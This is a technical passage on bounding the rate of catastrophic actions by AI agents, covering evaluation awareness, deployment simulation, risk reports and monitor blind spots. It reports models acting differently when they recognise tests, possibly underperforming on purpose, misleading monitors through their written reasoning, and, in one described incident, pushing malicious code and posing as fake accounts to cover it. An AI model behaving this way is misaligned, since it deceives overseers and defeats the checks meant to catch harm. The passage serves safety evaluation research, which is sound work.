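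Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves this under three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behavior only in a finite set of possible interactions.
- The agent's behavior may depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested, such as the format of a prompt.
- Two possible agents behave identically in every interaction the test can reach, and differently in others.

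The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the agent's actions. These factors are the same for both agents, so any rule that passes or fails an agent based on its test record passes both with the same probability.

The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, which states that two such agents exist. It therefore doesn't show that any real agent resembles the second one, or how likely that is. The theorem also doesn't require intent, because an agent that has merely learned to rely on some feature of its tests can fail in the same way as one that is hiding something.

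Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always surround the grid's bridge in tests but appear only half the time in deployment. Each rate below comes from 100,000 episodes.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce | 0.008% | 48.4% |

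The exact binomial bound from the second agent's test record is about 0.014%, less than 1/3,000 of its failure rate in deployment.

A language model can learn this kind of switch easily. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to output a "refuse" label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when it announced deployment. With the exact system prompts used in training, the model gave the right label for every new request. With reworded prompts, it gave the right label only 15.9% of the time and chose "comply" in just one of 1,440 deployment cases. This switch was too sensitive to wording to be dangerous, but the experiment shows that a model can hold two policies at once. It provides little evidence about whether models develop two policies without such training.

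Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a trigger appears in a share a of test inputs and a larger share b of deployment inputs, and raises the chance of harm by L. After m random tests, any estimate of the deployment rate has an expected error, in the worst case, of at least

(bL/4)(1 − a)^m.

Suppose the trigger always causes harm and appears in one test input in 100,000 but in 1% of deployment inputs. Then 10,000 tests leave an error of at least 0.23 percentage points in the estimated rate of harm in deployment, which is more than 2,000 times a target rate of one in a million.

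Testers who choose their own inputs face a much smaller guaranteed error, about two in a million in this example. Srivastava derives that figure by hiding the trigger at random among all inputs, which makes it equally rare, on average, in tests and in deployment. A trigger can be common in deployment and impossible for testers to find only if deployment contains something they can't produce, such as a secret key.

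### How far the rate can move

The total variation distance between tests and deployment, written ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let x be what the agent observes, and let h(x) be the chance that it then takes a catastrophic action. The deployment rate minus the test rate is

p_D − p_T = Σ [P_D(x) − P_T(x)] h(x).

Since h(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest for an agent that always does harm when x is more likely in deployment than in tests, and never otherwise. For that agent the sum is exactly ε. Therefore

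p_D ≤ p_T + ε

for every possible agent, whatever it knows or wants. Without further knowledge of the agent, the bound can't be improved.

Three million independent test episodes with no catastrophic action bound the rate in tests at one in a million. If ε is 1%, the bound for deployment is still just over 1%. To support a claim of one in a million for deployment, ε must also be below one in a million, so almost every deployment episode must be one that could just as well have been a test.

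For an agent, x has to cover a whole episode, including how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do. Small differences add up over the episode, so if each of 500 tool responses differs from a real one by a total variation of 1 in 10,000, ε for the episode can reach about 5%. Testers also have to define harm by the action, because a command that would destroy a real database does no damage in a sandbox.

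Santos-Grueiro gives a related bound based on mutual information, which measures how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If tests and deployment are equally likely and the observations reveal I nats (a unit of information), the total variation distance between the agent's behavior in tests and in deployment is at most √(2I). This bound can be much looser than ε. If a cue appears in one deployment episode in a million and never in tests, ε is one in a million, but the information bound is about 800 in a million.

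Total variation also counts differences that do little harm to an estimate. If coding makes up 20% of tests and 40% of deployment, ε is at least 20%, which makes the bound useless. But if nothing else differs, no task is more than twice as likely in deployment as in testing, so the rate can be at most twice as high.

To use this, suppose that situations in deployment are at most M times as likely as in tests, except for a group that makes up a share δ of deployment. Outside that group, P_D(x) ≤ M P_T(x), so harm there adds at most M p_T to the deployment rate. Inside it, the agent might always do harm, which adds at most δ. The result is

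p_D ≤ M p_T + δ.

M does the same job as the weight limit B for testers who favor some tasks over others, but it covers everything the agent can observe, and nobody sets it by design. With a million clean test episodes, the bound on p_T is 3 in a million, and the deployment bound becomes:

| M | δ | Upper bound on the deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 in a million |
| 10 | 0 | 30 in a million |
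| 10 | 1 in a million | 31 in a million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,030 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 in a million |

Deployment episodes with a cue that never appears in tests count toward δ. If live payment traffic appears in 30% of deployment episodes and no tests, δ is at least 30%. If testers add convincing imitation traffic to 1% of their tests, the cue no longer counts toward δ and requires an M of about 30. That is a large improvement, provided the agent can't tell the imitation from real traffic.

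### Why a failed classifier proves little

One check is to train a classifier to separate test transcripts from real ones. If it succeeds, ε is large. If it fails, ε may be small, or the classifier may have missed a cue that the agent would notice.

Even the best possible classifier would provide little evidence from one transcript. If the transcript is equally likely to come from either source, the classifier's accuracy is at most (1 + ε)/2. More transcripts help only slowly. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), which studies how to detect tampering with a deployed model, proves that with N samples, no test can have an advantage above Nε, where the advantage is the chance of raising an alarm when there is a difference minus the chance of raising one when there is none.

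| ε | Best accuracy on one transcript | Fewest transcripts for a 90% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 2 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 90 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 900 |
| 1 in a million | 50.00005% | 900,000 |

Suppose one real episode in 1,000 contains a sign that it is real, and the others are indistinguishable from tests. A classifier for telling real episodes from tests would have an accuracy of 50.05%, which rounds to chance. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees that sign could still cause a catastrophe in one real episode in 1,000.

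Measuring ε directly is no easier. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorts tasks into categories fixed in advance and compares how often each occurs in the two settings. With 10,000 tasks from each setting, its formula allows for a sampling error of at least 2.7 percentage points. Reducing that error to one in a million would take more than seven trillion tasks from each, and the comparison would still miss any differences within a category. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same kind of bound for false alarms and warns that a small deployment sample can't certify the distance unless something else restricts the distribution. Testers need to argue from how they built the test environment, for example that it runs the same software on the same traffic as deployment.

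### How well models recognize tests

Published experiments can give lower limits on ε. If a model sees one test transcript and one real transcript, and picks out the test with probability A, then

ε ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A)).

In *EvalDetectBench*, the twelve models had values of A from 0.76 to 0.89, so the lower bound on ε between its two sets of transcripts ranged from about 31% to 53%. The sets contained 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, including coding sessions and chats. Li and colleagues asked each model up to five questions per transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. They chose the questions separately for each model because a question that worked well for one could work poorly for another. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

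Much of this difference may come from the tasks, since few users send a chatbot exam questions. To separate the task from the setting, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from the institute's own sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model summarized the task in each session, and the researchers ran the same tasks in a test environment where another model played the user and made up the tool responses. They copied Claude Code's tools and message formats to make the environment realistic.

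Three Claude models then tried to identify the test transcript in each pair. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. This is a good result for the test environment, but it still implies an ε of at least about 13%, unless it was due to sampling error. An accuracy reliably below 50% would also mean that the transcripts differ, because reversing the answers would put it above 50%.

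The environment worked less well for the most important tasks, which tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues found that the models could tell these scenarios from real sessions, often because the stakes were unusually high. Suspicion caused by the task doesn't bias the estimate if deployment contains the same tasks, since the agent would be equally suspicious there. But the real sessions rarely involved anything so sensitive, so Souly and colleagues had few similar sessions to compare the scenarios with.

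Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught, and test records can't rule out such a model.

### Recognition without words

Developers often look for awareness by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Those remarks can become rarer while recognition improves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* recounts a comparison by AISI of two successive Claude models:

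| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Counting only remarks about being tested would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that such remarks are about as frequent in most of its safety tests as in deployment traffic, but the model's developers warn that a lack of remarks isn't evidence that the model is unaware.

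A model's internal activations might reveal that it is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. To check methods that look for this unstated awareness, researchers need to know when it is present. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues therefore built a model organism, a model trained to have the property under study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol.

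When the system prompt identified the model as one of this family, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 14.8% of answers to ordinary chat messages. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the rate below 1% on every dataset tested this way. The symbol is therefore related to evaluation, but it mostly reflects whether a prompt looks like an exam question. It appeared in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and almost never in tests with tools, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

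The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations, using methods built on the original model. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Best median score on four datasets |
|---|---|
| Linear probes, which look for a direction in the activations | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words | 0.72 |
| Activation Oracles, models that answer questions about activations | 0.63 |

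The best version of the Jacobian Lens scored 0.82 on chat messages and 0.52 on another dataset. These methods can't yet rule out test awareness, even in a model that relies on obvious cues. The experiment used only one trained model, and awareness that develops naturally could be easier or harder to detect.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI builds the test from real conversations. Its Deployment Simulation method, published in June 2026, produced the calculator-hacking forecast discussed earlier. A new model writes the next response in recent conversations with an older model. Automated graders check these responses for known kinds of misbehavior, and a separate audit searches for new kinds. The share of responses with each problem is the forecast of how often it will occur in deployment. After release, the same graders check real responses.

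Williams and colleagues applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts, coding agents and chats with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered their final forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

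In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across releases is a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The next table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | Forecast | Actual rate | Rate for the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
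| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The method did best in the first row, where it predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. Its forecast in the last row was 21 times too low. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, so the forecasts are estimates of the rate, not upper bounds on it.

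The registered comparisons were less favorable than the median error. Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue (p = 0.66). That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

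To find the source of the errors, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Usage also changes over time. For the median behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, so even a perfect forecast for one month could be wrong for the next.

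### Whether the replays look real

GPT-5.2 judged transcripts of its own real and simulated conversations, and transcripts from older kinds of tests. Separate monitors searched its reasoning for remarks about being evaluated and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about oversight.

| | Real use | Simulation | Scheming and reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | almost 100% |
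| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

The simulation is clearly much better than the older tests. But similar percentages don't show that ε is small, because two sets of transcripts can look equally test-like on average and still differ in other ways. Even the gap of 0.26 percentage points in the first row is about four standard errors if the conversations are independent, and it implies an ε of roughly 0.3% between the transcripts.

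The forecast errors point to a similar figure. If the same model runs in both settings, no rate can differ between them by more than ε. Fabricated facts were more common in real use by 195 per 100,000 responses, which would make ε at least about 0.2%. That is 2,000 times too large to support a claim about a rate of one in a million. Some of the gap may come from differences in how OpenAI ran the model, which it has since fixed.

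The comparison also left out a cue, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice that it didn't write them. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings of how test-like it looked. The effect persisted when they regenerated up to nine of the last messages.

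### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because testers can't restore every file and service its tools relied on, or safely let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

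A GPT-5.4 judge saw the real and simulated endings of a session and guessed which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had them all, close to the 50% expected from chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

This is the best published evidence that testers can imitate an agent's surroundings, but it rests on the failure of one classifier. The researchers had improved the judge and the simulator in turn over eight rounds, which makes the test harder than a single attempt would be. A more capable agent, or one that takes an unusual path through the code, might still notice flaws in the simulation. The simulator has the least information to draw on when an agent does something no earlier agent did, and catastrophic actions are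 likely to be new in this way.

### Forecasts from public data

Outside evaluators can't replay private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat instead, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models each wrote new final responses to about 100,000 conversations. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

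On the public WildChat data, GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although no model did this when the chats took place. But for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, so it is a poor stand-in for long tasks with tools.

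Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of these chats to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models had also been ranked using Petri, a tool that tests for serious misbehavior in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost the same. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency toward misalignment, or that common, minor failures may mostly determine both rankings. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking is much help in judging the risk of catastrophes.

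### How rare a behavior the method can reach

Most behaviors in the GPT-5.4 study occurred between 2 and 320 times per 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehavior above 2.9 per 100,000 after release only by assuming that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. OpenAI says its approach can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages a day would include 5,000 catastrophes.

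Bounding the failure rate below one in 10 million would take about 30 million independent replays with no failures. Each replay also covers only one chat response or the end of a coding session, while an agent may need hundreds of steps to cause a disaster.

Williams and colleagues propose replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterward, which could reduce the number of replays needed. This wouldn't make the replays more realistic. To establish a bound of 1 in 10 million, testers would still have to reduce ε from around 1 in 500 to below 1 in 10 million, or find a convincing limit on M and δ instead. Testers also can't learn from old conversations what a model will do with abilities that its predecessors lacked. If a new agent can make payments and the old one couldn't, every payment it handles belongs to δ.

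## Combining the pieces into a claim about deployment

Suppose a hosting company wants an AI agent to maintain its customers' databases. The company defines a catastrophic action as a command that would delete a customer's live database without permission. Its target population is the tasks it expects from customers in the first three months after release, about a million in total. Testers run the agent for 300,000 episodes, each with a separately drawn task and a new environment, and find no catastrophic action in the records.

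### From a clean record to a stated bound

The episodes share so little that the testers treat them as independent, which gives an upper bound of 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. They then correct it for events their detector may have missed, for a different mix of situations in deployment, and for situations that never came up in the tests:

| Correction | Input | Bound after this step |
|---|---|---|
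| None | 300,000 clean episodes | 10⁻⁵ |
| Missed events | Detector sensitivity of at least 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Different mix | Density ratio M of at most 3 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Untested situations | Share δ of at most 0.1% | 1.06 × 10⁻³ |

The density ratio limits how much more likely any tested situation can be in deployment than in the tests. The final bound is about 1 in 940. Over a million tasks, it allows for an average of 1,060 catastrophes, 1,000 of them from the 0.1% of tasks that involve untested situations. The formula assumes that the agent causes a catastrophe every time in those situations, because the testers have no evidence that it wouldn't.

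Running 2.7 million more episodes, for ten times as many tests, would lower the bound by only about 5%, to 1.006 × 10⁻³. Adding just 100 episodes could lower it much further if they faithfully reproduced the full range of untested situations. Those situations would then make up 0.033% of the tests and 0.1% of deployment, which is within the density ratio of 3. The last term would disappear, leaving a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵.

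The difficulty is knowing which 100 episodes to build. Anthropic realized only after its 2026 incidents that its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. The company has since added one to its pre-release tests, and it thinks other gaps probably remain.

The hosting company could also pass unfamiliar tasks to a person. If its software recognized 90% of them, δ would fall to 0.01% and the bound to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. But the software would have to recognize tasks that its designers had not foreseen.

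### Dividing the error allowance

The 95% confidence level in this calculation covers only the estimate based on the count of clean episodes, not the company's estimates of the detector's sensitivity and the share of untested situations. To have 95% confidence in all three, the company can divide the 5% error allowance among them before seeing any results. If the methods used to produce them fail in at most 3%, 1% and 1% of repetitions, all three estimates hold in at least 95% of repetitions, even if their errors are related.

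With a 3% allowance for error in the count, the first bound rises from 3/300,000 to 3.5/300,000. To support the claim that the detector's sensitivity is at least 0.5, with a 1% allowance for error, the testers can plant 20 catastrophic commands in the records and check that the detector finds at least 16. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.5 or less would find that many at most 0.6% of the time.

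To bound δ, reviewers can draw past customer tasks at random and look for a matching situation in the tests. If they check 4,603 tasks and find a match for every one, the untested share is at most 0.1%, again with 99% confidence. The combined bound is then 1.07 × 10⁻³, almost the same as before.

Since δ dominates the total, it should get most of the allowance. With 1% for the count, 1% for sensitivity and 3% for δ, the same data give a bound of 8.5 × 10⁻⁴, about a fifth lower.

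Several inputs remain judgments, which the 5% doesn't cover:

- The episodes are independent, although they all use test environments built by the same team.
- The planted commands are no easier to find than real ones would be.
- The reviewers notice every difference between tests and deployment that the agent could notice.
- Future customers will submit the same kinds of task as past ones.
- The density ratio is at most 3 for everything the agent observes.

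A tenfold error in the effective number of episodes, the sensitivity or the density ratio would raise the original bound from 1.06 to 1.6 in 1,000. A tenfold error in δ would raise it to about 10 in 1,000, so the reviewers' matching of tasks needs the most careful checking.

The company could say, "With 95% confidence, this version of the agent issues a catastrophic command in at most 0.09% of customer tasks, if the listed judgments are correct." Nearly all of that 0.09% reflects what the company hasn't tested, so the report should show the tested and untested parts separately.

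### Choosing a method

Only direct counting can supply the first number in this calculation. The other methods serve different purposes:

| Method | Access needed | Assumption that carries the result | Kind of guarantee | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | Enough time and money to run the agent very often | Episodes are independent draws from a known mix of tasks | Upper confidence bound | Many episodes in a few environments pass for strong evidence |
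| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from the model and an altered copy | The altered copy produces every important kind of failure | Estimate that is right on average, and a firm lower bound | The estimate is far too low but looks precise |
| Splitting | Ability to save and resume whole episodes | The agent approaches catastrophe through recognizable stages | Estimate without a reliable upper limit | A sudden catastrophe skips the stages |
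| Extreme value fit | A severity score for every episode | Catastrophes continue the pattern of near misses | Forecast that depends on the fitted curve | A separate cause produces no near misses |
| Conformal gate | Labeled episodes, and the power to stop the agent | Future episodes are exchangeable with past ones | Limit on the average harm that passes the gate | Tasks, tools or the agent change after calibration |

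Testers who have the model's weights but can't do millions of runs could use importance sampling to look for failures. If they have only commercial access and a sandbox they can restore, splitting is more practical. An extreme value fit has the fewest requirements, since it can use existing logs if the losses in them vary in size. A gate suits an operator who must decide which episodes to stop and doesn't need to know the agent's own failure rate.

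Using two methods can expose a mistake. If an extreme value fit gives 1 in 1,000 and the direct bound for the same test tasks is 2 in 100,000, at least one of the assumptions behind them is probably false.

### When no rate can be measured

Testers can count deleted databases, but quiet sabotage of safety research is much harder to count because people may not recognize a successful case from the records. For sabotage like this, developers instead argue from a series of claims about what the model can do, what it tends to do and what oversight would catch.

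Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this approach for "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the concern that a model with extensive access inside an organization could tamper with the organization's systems or decisions and make serious harm more likely later. The report considers eight pathways, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code and copying the model's weights to outside computers. Anthropic published it on August 14, 2026, and it covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

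Anthropic first sets aside harm outside the eight pathways and harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose, and argues that both are low. It divides the remaining risk into three kinds of misalignment, and the expected harm from each is

P × H × U,

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic assigns words instead of numbers:

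| Kind of misalignment | Probability P | Harm H | Unprevented share U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low for P and H combined | (see left) | Low |

Pervasive misalignment affects a wide range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under narrow conditions that tests can miss, like the untested situations in the database example. Anthropic is less confident about this kind.

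In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but nobody knows how to measure the factors. He also objects to treating context-dependent misalignment as much less dangerous, because the context might be the model's confidence that it isn't being tested, which could be rare in tests and very common in deployment.

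Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being caught. If that is true, the lack of observed sabotage is good evidence that little occurred. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence for the claim is that models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. But a model that recognized those tests could do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and more widespread evaluation awareness among the ways it could be wrong.

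The factors also need care because P and U are linked. Mowshowitz disputes the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, because such misalignment must already have escaped detection. Suppose there is a 95% chance that oversight is strong and catches 99% of problems, and a 5% chance that it is weak and catches 10%. Before testing, the chance of catching a given problem is about 95%. If oversight has already missed a problem once, it is probably weak, and the chance that it catches the problem next time is only 26%.

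### Repeated attempts and shared blind spots

For reversible harms inside the company, Anthropic also argues that a model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, that many of those attempts would take place where monitors are running, and that the monitors would probably detect at least one, after which staff would step in. Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately because one successful escape could be enough.

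If each attempt has a 30% chance of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all go unnoticed is 0.7^k. For 20 attempts, that is 0.08%. But detection failures may have a common cause. Let w be the probability that the monitors have a blind spot that hides every attempt. To keep the average detection rate at 30%, the rate must be 0.3/(1 − w) when there is no blind spot. The chance of missing all k attempts is then

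w + (1 − w)[1 − 0.3/(1 − w)]^k.

| Attempts | Independent failures | 5% chance of a shared blind spot | 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 19% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴% | 5.0% | 20% |

All three columns have the same detection rate for a single attempt, so testers can't tell them apart by measuring it. After 20 attempts, the third column's chance of having missed every time is about 250 times the first column's, and more attempts barely reduce it.

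There is direct evidence of a shared cause. The model's written reasoning misled the monitors that would have missed Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, and the same reasoning would probably mislead them again in a second attempt. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic didn't notice the open internet access in its own evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted a review. An unnoticed setting like that can affect every run at once. He also doubts that staff would recognize dangerous misalignment among the milder kinds they already see and tolerate.

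Using different monitors reduces the problem if their blind spots differ. If two monitors each have a 20% chance of a blind spot, the chance that both have one is 4% when the causes are unrelated, but it stays at 20% when the same false explanation gets past both. Anthropic reports that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviors from its incidents, unlike the monitors that read the model's reasoning afterward. That suggests the blind spots differ, although the company tested these monitors on incidents it already knew about.

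Noticing an attempt doesn't guarantee that anyone stops the model either. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project during AISI's test. An outside developer spotted the code and warned about it. The model then posted reassurances from a fake account and pretended to fix the problem. Human review kept the code out, but the model kept trying until it reached its token limit.

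Control evaluations address U more directly, by assuming that a model attempts harm and testing whether oversight catches it.

### What METR's reviews add

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

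Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but not whether the monitors work or whether Anthropic left out relevant records. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about U.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted report and other materials. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misaligned behaviors that the assessment had missed. It was more confident that the risk was low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

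### Updating after release

Deployment evidence can quickly become stronger than test evidence, because deployment episodes come from the target population. The hosting company no longer needs the density ratio or δ, only the detector's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is still at least 0.5, about 5,700 clean customer tasks give the same bound as the 300,000 test episodes did, and 100,000 give a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵.

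Collecting this evidence could cause harm. If the true rate were 1.06 in 1,000, the first 5,700 tasks would include six catastrophic actions on average. The company could therefore begin with a few customers and keep backups that the agent can't see or reach. A deletion would still count as a catastrophic action, but staff could restore the data.

The deployment record must also include situations where the harm in question could occur. Weeks of public use, like those METR took into account, provide little evidence about sabotage of safety research if ordinary users rarely give a model the chance to commit it. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from external use unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

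Some incidents also come to light late. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an attack by an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August, months after METR's review. It happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it shows how incomplete a recent record can be. If customers may take a month to report a missing database, the company should leave the latest month out of its count of clean episodes.

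Because the company will check the record every day, it needs a bound that stays valid under repeated looks. With the betting method, a stake set in advance at θ = 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, the bounds after 100,000 customer tasks are:

| Catastrophes found | Upper bound on the average rate so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The company would have to divide the 5% allowance between the test bound and the deployment bound if it wanted to report whichever was lower.

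Giving the agent a new tool can undo most of this progress. If the company lets the agent issue refunds and 2% of tasks use that ability, δ rises by up to two percentage points, and the bound from the original tests rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. The company can avoid this by testing the agent on refund tasks before enabling the tool, or by limiting its claim to tasks that don't involve refunds.

A new model version needs new tests, but it may not need 300,000 episodes. With 30,000 clean episodes and the other inputs unchanged, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.06 × 10⁻³ for the old version. To reuse the old version's results, the company would have to assume that the new version is no more dangerous. Better behavior in tests isn't enough to justify that assumption. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5 in their simulations. XenoSpectrum reports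 that Anthropic names improved training as a possible cause, while AISI can't rule out that the models recognized the evaluation.

Claims of this kind also need a date. AISI's runs with Mythos 5 took place from July 25 to 28, ten days after the period covered by Anthropic's *Risk Report* ended. The list behind the report's claim about known misalignment was therefore out of date before publication.

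The circumstances of a catastrophe can be more informative than the number of catastrophes. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's database within its first 500 tasks. That is consistent with the overall claim of 1.06 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of at least one catastrophe in 500 tasks is 41%. But if the deletion happened on an ordinary task of a kind the tests included, the relevant bound is 6 × 10⁻⁵. At that rate the chance was at most 3%, so one of the inputs behind the bound is probably wrong.

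Investigators can look for the faulty input by running the detector on the record of the deletion and searching the tests for similar situations. If the detector misses the deletion, the company should lower its estimate of sensitivity and search the old test records again. If the situation was much rarer in tests than in use, the density ratio was too low. If the situation was unlike any test, the deletion is consistent with the original claim, but the company should check how common such situations are and add them to its tests. If the company patches the agent, the count of clean episodes for the new version starts at zero.
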